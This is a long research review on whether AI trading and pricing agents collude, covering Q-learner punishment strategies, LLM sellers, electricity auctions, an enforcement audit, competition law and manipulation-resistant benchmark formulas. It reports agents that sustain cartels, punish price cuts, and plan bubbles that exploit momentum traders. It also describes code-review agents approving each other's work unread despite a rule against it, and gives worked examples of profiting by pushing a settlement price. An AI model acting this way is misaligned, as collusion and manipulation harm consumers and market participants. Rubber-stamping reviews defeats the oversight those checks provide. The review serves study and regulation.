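That score is less impressive than it looks, because the permitted orders lie almost entirely between the two benchmarks, and two traders who picked among them at random would score about 0.68. Better evidence that the learners had learned to collude is that the score fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the learners' memory. The learners could evidently find the competitive orders, and they avoided them only when they could react to past prices.

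### With little noise, learners punish a suspicious price

With little noise, the learners end up following a price-trigger strategy like the one Green and Porter described for firms. They trade cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce. After too extreme a price, they trade aggressively for a period or two and then return to caution.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected noise orders after training. A shock of 0.25% of a typical learner's order caused no reaction. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all caused about the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. The learners also punished a deviation when the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively.

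The learners never work out that a rival has cheated. Dou and colleagues explain how they can still arrive at this strategy:

1. Early in training, both learners mostly trade at random. Against a rival who trades at random, a large order earns more on average than a small one, so both learners come to prefer large orders.
2. As they explore less, both trade aggressively and prices become extreme. They settle into competition, and their estimates of what they can earn after an extreme price fall to a low level.
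3. Occasionally, both happen to trade cautiously and the price is moderate. At first, each learner still prefers a large order in this situation. But a large order leads back to extreme prices and low profits, so its estimate falls each time the learner uses it.
4. The estimates for small orders hardly change in the meantime, because the learners rarely use them. Eventually the estimate for large orders drops below them, and both learners switch to small orders. Prices then stay moderate, profits rise, and the learners keep trading cautiously.

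After an extreme price, a large order still has the highest estimate, so the strategy punishes deviations. Patience also matters, as it did for Ann and Beth. When the researchers reduced the weight the learners put on future profits, the learners colluded less.

This kind of collusion needs a price that reveals what the traders did. In the main low-noise experiment, the standard deviation of the noise orders was about 0.1% of a typical learner's order. By the paper's figures, price-trigger strategies dominated only when that ratio was no higher than about 3%.

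Price-trigger collusion requires many investors who ignore news, as well as low noise. Without those investors, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders, and informed traders have to hide their information by trading little relative to the noise. The price then mostly reflects noise, however little there is, so nobody can use it to detect cheating. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain price-trigger collusion in such a market.

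This condition is hard to meet for traders who push a settlement price, because they would have to trade repeatedly in a market where their own orders account for nearly all of the unexpected price movement. A thin market just before settlement comes closest to that.

### With much noise, learners give up on large orders too soon

When noise trading is heavy, the learners also earn more than competing traders would, but they don't punish deviations. When the researchers forced one learner to trade more aggressively, the other did not react.

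The cause is a bias in how they learn. Suppose a learner places a large buy order in a period when noise traders happen to buy heavily too. The price jumps and the learner takes a big loss, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them. It then gets no new results to correct the estimate. If the noise traders had sold instead, the learner would have made a large profit and kept placing large orders until later results brought its estimate back down. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than estimates that are too high. Noise affects the profit on large orders the most, so the learner is most likely to abandon those.

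Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". They count both as collusion because profits are above the competitive level and a trader could gain at the others' expense by deviating. Only the price-trigger strategy meets the stricter standard of tacit collusion, which requires enforcement.

At the paper's standard settings, the learners in the noisy market scored about 0.7, hardly different from the 0.68 of random picking. A larger α, which strengthens the bias towards small orders, raised scores to between 0.8 and 0.9, so the bias is real. With an α of 0.001, scores fell to about 0.1.

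A firm could therefore profit by training its algorithm better than its rivals train theirs. Dou and colleagues found that a learner with a small α gained at the expense of one with a large α. They argue that firms may not do this, because if every firm improved its algorithm, all would earn less. In their tests, learners allowed to choose their own α settled on high values. But a firm's engineers would have little reason to leave the choice to the algorithm, and a single firm that ignored the group's interest would upset the arrangement.

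The same bias appears in simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that their Q-learners all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. They attribute this to the "hot stove effect", a learner's tendency to avoid an action that once turned out badly. The result resembled a bank run, so the bias doesn't always work in the learners' favor.

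This bias would affect Ann and Beth differently depending on when the noise arrives. If unrelated trading moves the price before settlement, buying more of the underlying reduces Ann's risk, because each unit she buys at the settlement price cancels her exposure on one contract. The bias would then favor larger pushes, as collusion would. If most of the risk comes after settlement, while she still holds the asset, the bias would favor smaller pushes. Nobody appears to have tested this.

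The closest evidence on their game comes from simulations that Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak published in 2008. According to Dou and colleagues, the simulated firms, which used Q-learning in repeated Cournot games, typically earned more than the competitive profit but seldom as much as a perfect cartel would.

### What collusion does to the market

Cautious trading by informed traders makes prices less accurate. In the two-trader benchmark, competition moves the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. Dou and colleagues measure the information in prices by how much informed orders vary compared with noise orders. By this measure, a cartel reduces the information in prices by about 44%.

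Liquidity also falls, as measured by how little a noise trader's order changes the market maker's position. With little noise, nearly all of the learners' profits come from the investors who ignore news.

In the low-noise market, collusion weakened once there were more than about four learners, and prices became more accurate as the number rose to nine. In the noisy market, profits moved further above the competitive level as the number of learners increased. This is the opposite of what the paper's theory predicts, although the paper says the two agree.

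### Learners that plan ahead

The Q-learners in these experiments react to the last period but don't plan a series of trades. In a follow-up paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji study learners that do plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes AI planning as technology that lets agents pursue long-term goals by anticipating the effects of their current actions.

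In the results Goldstein summarizes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the market contains momentum traders, who buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling. When the asset's true value increases, the planning learners all buy and drive the price above that value. The momentum traders follow. The learners then sell together, and the price falls back to the true value. In slides on the same work, Goldstein (2026) calls this a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal". Knowledge at Wharton's article on the research, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), describes the momentum traders as the ones being manipulated.

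Coordinating a bubble is harder than trading cautiously. Goldstein notes that people are thought to need explicit communication to do it, and that ordinary Q-learners behave differently in the same market. Something like a price-trigger strategy supports the coordination, but he says that isn't enough to sustain it.

Timing is one likely difficulty, because each learner has an incentive to sell just before the others. If all of them tried, the bubble would end before it had grown. The learners also depend on the momentum traders to keep following a pattern that loses money. Real momentum traders might stop, or start selling early too.

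Goldstein shows a typical path of prices and trades but no profit figures, so it is hard to tell how close the learners came to the best possible scheme. The result still goes beyond the pump and dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner discovered, because that learner had no partners to coordinate with.

Planning could also help traders who hold contracts, because pushing a settlement price takes several steps, from buying the contracts to getting rid of the asset.

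### Electricity auctions

In many electricity auctions, a single clearing price works much like a settlement price. Generators offer power at a stated price. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for every generator whose offer was accepted.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts, and one firm owns two plants that can each produce 30 megawatts at a cost of €20 per megawatt-hour. Its rivals offer 50 megawatts at €20 and another 50 at €60. If everybody offers power at cost, the price is €20. If the firm withholds one plant, the operator has to buy some of the €60 power, which raises the price to €60 for all sellers. The firm then makes a profit of €40 on each of its remaining 30 megawatts, or €1,200 an hour.

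The firm could earn even more by offering the second plant at €59. The operator would still need 20 megawatts from it, so the firm would earn €39 on each of 50 megawatts, or €1,950 an hour. Either way, the rivals also receive the higher price on their cheap power without giving anything up, just as Ann benefits when only Beth pushes.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators that used reinforcement learning to raise or lower their offers. They ran 18 versions of the market for 100,000 rounds each, varying demand, cost differences, and whether the power lines could become congested.

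Without congestion, the generators' prices were only modestly above the competitive level. Congestion raised them much more, because a generator that supplies an area with limited transmission lines faces less competition. Congestion also makes prices differ from place to place, so there is no longer a single clearing price.

The researchers chose the three most suspicious versions for further tests, all of them with congestion. Their criteria are a useful attempt to separate collusion from ordinary market power:

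- **Punishment.** They made one generator maximize its immediate profit and checked whether the others lowered their offers for a while and then forgave it.
- **Short-sightedness.** They retrained the generators with little memory and little concern for future profits. Collusion depends on both, so they expected lower offers.
- **Temptation.** They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable immediate response, to see whether the first to deviate gained at first and lost later.

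The researchers judged both low-demand versions consistent with collusion on all three criteria. In one of them, two generators punished while a third held back, perhaps because its help wasn't needed. The medium-demand version met none of the criteria, and the researchers attributed its high prices to market power alone.

The second test supports collusion less clearly than that verdict suggests. Short-sighted generators did not consistently make lower offers, but Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still counted the test as supportive because the punishment disappeared. Their result shows that the generators had learned to punish, but that much of the high price did not depend on punishment.

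The generators were not fully independent during training either, because the software that evaluated each one's decisions could use joint market information, which competing firms would not normally share. The study also tested no version with a single clearing price, so it provides little evidence about collusion in the simplest kind of auction.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The learners in Dou and colleagues' experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. Polymarket's Bitcoin contract has about 105,000 five-minute rounds a year, so even 20 million periods would take 190 years. In a market with a new period every second, learning would take between about eight months and almost 1,600 years. The strict stopping rule accounts for only a million of those periods. The electricity generators trained for far fewer periods, but their 100,000 hourly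 auctions would still take more than 11 years.

Firms can avoid the wait by training their algorithms in a simulation first, but they would then have to simulate their rivals too. An algorithm trained against copies of itself may learn to cooperate with those copies, yet it has no particular reason to cooperate with a competitor's program that reacts differently. Cooperation therefore depends partly on how similar the firms' algorithms are.

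In the main experiments, the learners used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary. When they gave the two learners values of α that differed by up to a factor of 100, profits in the low-noise market stayed above the competitive level. But this was a mild test, because both were still Q-learners with the same information and the same choice of orders. A stronger test would pair a Q-learner with a different kind of algorithm, or with a person.

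The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on research by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, who studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had grown more similar as AI use spread. Based on their model, a profitable trading signal could now lose half its extra return in about 18 months, down from five to seven years. This is closer to the opposite of a cartel, because traders who rush into the same trade compete away the profit that a cartel would protect.

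No study has shown learning algorithms colluding in a live financial market. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't easily look for it. He also argues that simulations of AI traders are quite credible because, unlike people in a laboratory, the algorithms don't know they are in an experiment. But an algorithm can behave the same way in a live market and still get different results there, because the simulated market has a fixed number of traders, an unchanging environment and no newcomers attracted by high profits.

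Adoption may also be too limited so far. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes an April assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. The committee warned that the risk could grow quickly, but it was referring to generative and agentic AI, not Q-learners.

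The nearest evidence from a live market comes from German petrol stations. Dou and colleagues cite work on them by Stephanie Assad and co-authors as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. Collusion is easier in this setting because a station can see exactly what its competitor across the road is charging.

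## Do language-model traders collude, or only look as if they do?

Language models often charge high prices in experiments. Researchers have often called this collusion, but a model may also charge high prices because it misjudges the market or favors round numbers. Only a test of whether models punish rivals for undercutting them can distinguish collusion from these other causes, and most studies have not run one. None of the models held contracts tied to a benchmark, so the evidence on whether they would work together to move one is again indirect.

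### High prices without communication

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two competing sellers each use a language model, originally GPT-4, to set prices. After every round, each model received both prices and its own sales. The researchers instructed each model to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation, describing demand, or revealing that the rival was a program. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, without the long training that Q-learners need.

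Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, with a version that pointed out that a lower price could sell more units.

The models wrote out their reasoning, and those with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. To find out whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a run and replaced a model's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The model then set a substantially higher price.

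This shows that reasoning about price wars raises prices, but not that the rival would have started one. The evidence for retaliation is that a model tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. But sellers who care only about today's profit also do this, because a rival's lower price makes cutting their own more profitable.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar game. Most of the sellers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model small enough to run locally. The researchers told "patient" sellers to value each round at 95% of the one before, and "short-sighted" sellers to ignore the future. They ran each version ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

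| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
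| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The short-sighted pairs used the same model and priced competitively, so the patient pairs' high prices did not come simply from a failure to understand demand. Prices also fell when one seller could not see the other's prices, as we would expect if the sellers were watching each other for cheating. These results are good indirect evidence of collusion, but Keppo and colleagues never forced a seller to deviate. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever the cause.

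The finding that extra sellers break up collusion is less secure. The percentages are all calculated from $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and the paper's demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Against those prices, the sellers charged about 46%, 23% and 15% too much. Five sellers never settled on a common high price within 1,000 rounds, but their prices stayed above the competitive level.

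The three sellers' price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market with three sellers. It is also twice their $1 cost, so sellers who just doubled their costs would have looked like a perfect cartel.

### Sellers who can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let sellers send each other messages. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Five buyers valued metal at $100 per lot, five sellers valued it at $80 per lot, and each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In the main comparison, the researchers ran ten sessions with seller messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1 for every trader.

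When sellers could exchange messages, they asked for higher and more similar prices, and a second language model that scored their reasoning found more signs of coordination. In some sessions, the researchers added a message from the sellers' chief executive threatening to decommission them if their profit margins weren't healthy. In others, the researchers warned the sellers that a regulator was reading their messages. The table gives the average trade price, the five sellers' combined profit, and a rough estimate of lots sold, calculated by dividing the combined profit by the average margin over $80.

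| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' profit | Lots sold, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, regulator watching | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, pressure from chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, pressure and regulator | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price. With messages, the trade price was not statistically distinguishable from $90, although the asking prices were higher. Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect on the trade price, and the regulator's presence did nothing to offset it.

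These sellers' messages show that they tried to coordinate, but most of their lots went unsold. Together they made less than a third of the $1,500 they would have made if everybody had traded at the competitive price of $90. A perfect cartel could have made almost $3,000 by selling every lot just below $100.

The choice of $90 is also somewhat arbitrary. At any price between $80 and $100, all five buyers want to buy and all five sellers want to sell, so competition doesn't favor one price over another. A seller who can find a buyer at $96 gains nothing by undercutting the others.

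*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a market copied from Vernon Smith's 1962 experiments with people, which has a single competitive price. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers had a different limit price, and supply met demand at $2.00 with six trades. The traders could not send messages. The researchers ran each of three models ten times, with five rounds per run. The table gives the averages for the final round, and its last column shows how far a trade typically was from $2.00.

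| Traders | Trades | Price | Distance from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% |

No model's market converged on the competitive price as Smith's did. Two ended above it, and GPT-5.4's ended below it, which a sellers' cartel would be unlikely to aim for. GPT-5.4 mostly improved its offers by one cent at a time, so many rounds ended before buyers and sellers agreed on a price.

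Agrawal and colleagues treated one-cent reductions in asking prices as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues found that both buyers and sellers made such moves, and they warn against interpreting these moves or high prices as collusion. But they did not test for retaliation, so their results weaken the evidence for collusion but do not rule collusion out.

### Changing partners

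If an arrangement between two agents depends on what they have learned about each other, replacing one should end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that check each other's code. Under the rules, an agent may approve its partner's work only after reading a complete log. The log never fits in the messages the agents can send, but the reward usually favors approval. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both approve anyway.

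The study used 15 pairs of agents for each of three models, all pairs that already approved work without reading it. When one agent's memory was wiped and the reward stopped, that agent never approved unread work, but its partner, which kept its memory, still did so in 73% of cases with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

While the reward was still running, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent returned to mutual approval within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of fresh agents. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs with one experienced agent and 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. All the DeepSeek pairs did so, whether or not one agent was experienced. Bringing in a newcomer that used a different model did not reliably prevent the return to mutual approval. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the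 behavior completely.

These agents were breaking a rule together, but neither can gain by betraying the other. An agent earns points for judging its partner's work correctly, so it benefits from approving good work whatever the partner does. The arrangement therefore needs no punishment to sustain it. A habit that persists under these conditions might not survive in a market, where a trader who betrays a cartel takes money from the other members.

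Cahyono also tried GPT-6-Luna in two small market pilots, but neither produced a usable test. In the pricing game, prices settled near the monopoly level in three of five markets. When a new seller replaced one of the two original sellers, prices left that range in most rounds, but only because the new seller opened near the highest price it was allowed to charge. In the double auction, sellers whose memories had been wiped copied the last public price.

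The pilots failed as tests of persistence because fresh sellers did not start out competitive, but they are a useful warning against inferring collusion from high prices alone. Before it had any history with its rival, GPT-6-Luna charged more than a monopolist would, so its high price can't be evidence that the two had reached an understanding.

### A test for enforcement

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed an audit in October 2026 that makes an agent cheat and measures the response. They applied it to the pricing game and to the Kyle market, in which informed traders earn more as a group by trading cautiously. The main test works as follows:

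1. Run the market until the agents have settled into a pattern.
2. Copy everything, including the agents' histories and notes and the random numbers that will determine later events.
3. In the copy, force one agent to deviate for a single round, by cutting its price by 10% or placing a more aggressive order.
4. Let both versions continue, and compare what the rival does in each.
5. Add up the deviating agent's profit over that round and the next several, to see whether cheating paid.

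Suppose both sellers are charging $1.81, and the test forces one down to $1.63 in the copy. If the other charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges $1.81 in that round of the original, it has matched the cut in full. Because both versions use the same random numbers, the forced cut should be the only cause of the difference. But OpenAI's service doesn't reproduce its models' answers exactly, so the results for those models are noisier.

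A seller that thinks only about current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response as evidence of collusion. Where their data allow, they also require that cheating lose money.

Placebo tests use agents that cannot be colluding, such as a trader alone in the market or a seller told to care only about the current round. If these agents produce the same prices as the supposed cartel, the prices are not evidence of collusion.

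Another test changes the scale of the market. If every price and cost is ten times as high, a real cartel's prices should be too. In the Kyle market, if noise traders trade twice as much, both competitors and cartels should double their orders. A trader following a fixed rule does not adjust, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is an example. The table gives the orders when the asset is worth $1 more than expected.

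| Noise trading | Competitive order | Cartel order | Qwen3-8B's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard amount | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Twice the standard amount | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 |

The model ordered nearly the same amount each time. It would seem extremely competitive to a researcher who tested only the top row, but more restrained than a cartel to one who tested only the bottom row.

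The audit also has to detect punishment when agents do punish. Tran and Yu told some models to retaliate, and the audit detected the retaliation in most cases. It missed Qwen3-8B when the model could see only the market's total orders, because noise kept setting off false alarms. The audit clearly detected punishment by the pricing game's Q-learners, which earlier research had also found to punish. They cut their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, and cheating lost money.

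Q-learners in the Kyle market failed the test for collusion. Their orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but neither learner reacted when the other deviated, and deviating was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the learners' cautious trading to the learning bias that Dou and colleagues had identified. In a version with little noise, where Dou and colleagues had found punishment, the learners did respond to deviations, but too weakly to make them unprofitable.

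### What training teaches a language model

Firms might train a language model on its own trading profits instead of using it as released. Tran and Yu did this mainly with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available.

When the model trained against copies of itself in the pricing game, it learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive price. It kept the same 50-cent markup when the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, which raised its cost to $10. In the Kyle market, it learned to order a number of units equal to the asset's value given in its instructions. With heavy noise trading, this rule happened to earn as much as a cartel, but the model did not respond to its rival and traded the same way when alone.

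Other copies trained against a rival that always charged the model's last price. They learned to keep prices high, because the rival matched every cut in the next round. A third group trained against a rival programmed to undercut them about half the time, unless they started a costly price war. They learned to match the cuts but never learned to start the price war, which would have earned them more.

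Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Models from both groups charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Their prices were too similar to tell the groups apart, but the audit found that they responded differently to a price cut. In the group trained against the copying rival, a 10% cut drew no response and was profitable. In the clearest pair from the other group, the rival matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money.

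The second kind of pair enforced a cartel that nobody had trained it to form, although only four of the nine training runs produced one. The enforcement was also weak, because matching a price cut removes the cheater's advantage only from the next round onward. These sellers already charged more than the monopoly price, so a cut of 5% or less was still profitable.

The model failed to learn the price war because it tried one in at most 23 of roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. When the researchers forced it to start price wars in a tenth of those responses, it did learn them, but mostly in the situations where they had been forced. A model that never tries pushing a settlement price would likewise be unlikely to learn it this way.

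### What untrained models do

Most firms would use a model without such training, as Agrawal and Keppo's groups did. Tran and Yu tested thirteen untrained models, and in the Kyle market none punished a rival unless told to. These models also earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no cartel profit to protect. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the audit, placed orders close to the competitive level at every scale.

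A trader can arrive at the cartel's order by misjudging its rival. In the standard Kyle market with an asset worth $1 more than expected, a lone trader does best to order about 1.06 units. A trader who expects its rival to order that much does best to order half as much, 0.53. Two traders who reason this way place exactly the cartel's orders, although each is trying to maximize only its own profit and neither would react to cheating.

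In the pricing game, six open models set average prices from slightly above the competitive level to far above the monopoly level. For nearly all of them, changing the currency scale changed how collusive they looked. GPT-5.2, tested with Fish and colleagues' instructions, was the exception among the prompted models. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing current profit would have matched 37% of it, and this response disappeared when the researchers told it to ignore the future. Its profits were too noisy to show whether cheating lost money.

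GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs, but did not retaliate when the researchers cut a rival's price. In a version of the Kyle market with messages, Qwen3-8B traders mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened or carried out punishment for cheating. A regulator who relied only on what these models wrote would greatly overestimate how many of them form cartels.

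### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is over GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with it, while Tran and Yu found cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The model, its reasoning setting and the instructions were meant to be the same, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two papers measure collusion. Fish and colleagues ask whether prices and profits are above the competitive level. In Tran and Yu's sessions, the average price was above even the monopoly price, but the average profit was only 14% above the competitive level, a gap that could be due to chance.

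Session length may also matter. Tran and Yu ran 100 to 150 rounds instead of the original 300, and in two of the eight sessions prices were still falling at round 100. With more rounds, prices in those sessions might have moved closer to the cartel price, or fallen past it to the competitive price.

Tran and Yu's results also undermine Fish and colleagues' statistical evidence for punishment, because a model told to care only about the current round showed the same link between its price and its rival's last price. Fish and colleagues' other evidence holds up better. GPT-5.2 did retaliate in the audit, as its talk of price wars suggested it would, though this seldom led to cartel profits.

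Differences between models and instructions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Keppo and colleagues' patient sellers reached high prices in all ten runs, while Tran and Yu found that two other open models priced near the competitive level when given Fish and colleagues' instructions. Nobody has applied the audit to Keppo and colleagues' sellers. They would be a good test because their response to patience and information already looks strategic.

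The results on mixing models differ, but they agree that different language models can still coordinate. Keppo and colleagues found that a Q-learner disrupted coordination but a smaller language model did not, and Cahyono found that newcomers from other model families often joined the coordination. Two firms that buy different language models therefore can't assume that their agents will compete.

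Conclusions about current models are uncertain. The newest model that any of these studies put in a market is GPT-6-Luna, which appeared only in Cahyono's pilots. Judging by its name, it belongs to the same generation as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, but none of the studies tested Astra. GPT-5.2 was the only prompted model to retaliate without being told to, and it is more capable than the open models tested alongside it. If more capable models are better able to retaliate, tests of older models would understate the risk. GPT-5.5 traded competitively, which is a reason not to assume this, although it was playing a different game.

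### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between firms, not high prices. In the United States, a price-fixing case requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Firms that keep prices high only because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts them have usually not broken the law, so even if two models failed Tran and Yu's audit outright, their conduct might still be legal.

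The messages in Agrawal and colleagues' auction come closer to an offence than GPT-5.2's silent retaliation, even though they earned the sellers little, because U.S. law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal whether or not it succeeds. It is less clear whether two programs can make such an agreement for firms that never asked for one.

U.S. officials have signaled that firms shouldn't rely on this uncertainty. Keppo and colleagues report that one Justice Department official warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Fish and colleagues quote another, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

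The right remedy also depends on whether enforcement or habit keeps prices high. If sellers punish each other's price cuts, hiding their prices from one another can break the arrangement. If each seller adds a fixed amount to its costs, hiding prices won't help, but better instructions might, and a rival that undercuts them will take their customers without starting a price war.

Recent legal changes mostly concern firms that share pricing software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over its use of their private data. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to restrict that use. Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiment supports the case because prices fell when one seller had less information. But the information that seller lost was its rival's prices, which are public in many markets.

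Since January 2026, California's competition law has covered "common pricing algorithms", which are methods used by two or more parties that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. Two firms whose agents run on the same language model and watch each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would not break this rule without an agreement or pressure. New York's law on rents, which took effect in December 2025, goes further. It covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow the recommendations of software that coordinates rents, even if they have never dealt with each other.

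Neither state's law was written for traders who push a settlement price. Manipulation law may apply to them more easily, because a trader can break it without agreeing to anything with other traders. Proving a program's intent is still hard, though.

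## Which settlement formula is hardest for one trader to move?

A settlement formula can make pushing the price unprofitable for both people and programs, without anyone having to prove intent. It also has to estimate the asset's price accurately, since a contract that always paid the same amount would be impossible to manipulate but useless. The best formula depends on how quickly the effect of a push fades and how much the push costs, and the formula that is hardest to move may not be the most accurate.

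### Averaging the price

The trader in the earlier example holds *q* = 100 contracts and raises the price by λ = one cent with each unit she buys. Suppose the contracts settle on the average price at *T* separate moments, and the effect of her buying on the price fades before the next moment. To raise the average by λ*x*, she now has to buy *x* units at each moment. Her contracts still gain *q*λ*x*, but her trades lose *T*λ*x*² instead of λ*x*². Her most profitable purchase is *q*/(2*T*) units at each moment, which moves the settlement price by λ*q*/(2*T*) and earns her λ*q*²/(4*T*). The distortion and the profit both fall by a factor of *T*.

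With ten moments, she buys 5 units at each, raises the settlement price by 5 cents instead of 50, and makes $2.50 instead of $25. A fee of 20 cents a unit would then stop her, because each unit she buys adds only 10 cents to the value of her contracts. With a single price, she would still make $16 after the same fee.

Averaging protects binary contracts too. In the earlier example, a trader spent $200 to move the price by $20 and collect $1,000. If the settlement price were averaged over ten moments, she would have to make that push ten times, spending $2,000 to collect the same $1,000. The farthest strike she could profitably reach would drop from about $45 away to about $14.

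All this assumes that pushes fade quickly. If a push lasts until the end of the window and then fades, the trader with 100 contracts can buy 50 units at the first moment, raise all ten prices by 50 cents and make $25, as if there were no averaging. If half of each push remains at the next moment, her best plan raises the average by about 9 cents and earns about $4.60, nearly twice as much as when pushes fade completely by the next moment. Ten prices taken a second apart therefore give less protection than ten prices taken a minute apart.

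### How much should each trade count?

Many benchmarks average the prices of trades, so their administrators must decide how much each trade counts. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study this choice for an administrator who wants to minimize the average squared error between the benchmark and the asset's true value. The administrator sees each trade's price and size but not the trader's contracts. An honest trade's price is the true value plus a random error. A manipulator shifts her price by some further amount and loses that amount on every unit she trades.

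If nobody manipulated, the best benchmark would count all trades equally, because in the model a small trade reveals as much about the true value as a large one. But equal weights would make manipulation very cheap. Duffie and Dworczak cite a reported strategy in which oil traders sold a small amount at a loss to lower the published price, then bought shiploads at that price. A robust benchmark must therefore give tiny trades almost no weight.

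The best formula gives larger trades more weight, but the weight levels off for large trades. If the largest trades counted the most, the traders with the most to gain from manipulation would make trades of that size.

Weighting each trade in proportion to its size can sometimes deter everyone from manipulating the benchmark. Suppose 500 units trade in total, and a trader with 100 contracts buys at 10 cents above the true value. She loses 10 cents on each unit and raises the benchmark by one five-hundredth of that, which adds only 2 cents to the total value of her contracts. She would need more than 500 contracts to profit. Duffie and Dworczak prove that if anyone holds more than 500, no other way of weighting trades by size can deter everyone either.

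Libor was far beyond this limit. Duffie and Dworczak cite an estimate of $200 trillion for the contracts tied to it, while the volume of the underlying loans between banks was tiny by comparison. The limit may also be too high for an open market, because the model assumes that a manipulator distorts only the price of her own trade. In practice, her trading can also raise the prices at which other people trade.

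Deterring every trader from manipulating may not give the most accurate benchmark, even where it is possible. The table shows one of Duffie and Dworczak's numerical examples with ten traders. An error of 1 is the average squared error of a single honest price.

| How trades count | Chance that a trader manipulates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights for accuracy | 28% | 0.142 |
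| In proportion to size, up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| In proportion to size, with no cap | 7% | 0.19 |

The volume-weighted average price (VWAP), in the bottom row, gives the fewest traders a reason to manipulate but has the largest error. Most of the extra error arises because the VWAP gives small trades little weight, not because of manipulation. By the model's formulas, its error would be about 0.17 even if everybody traded honestly. Duffie and Dworczak acknowledge that large trades may have more accurate prices in practice, in which case the VWAP would lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

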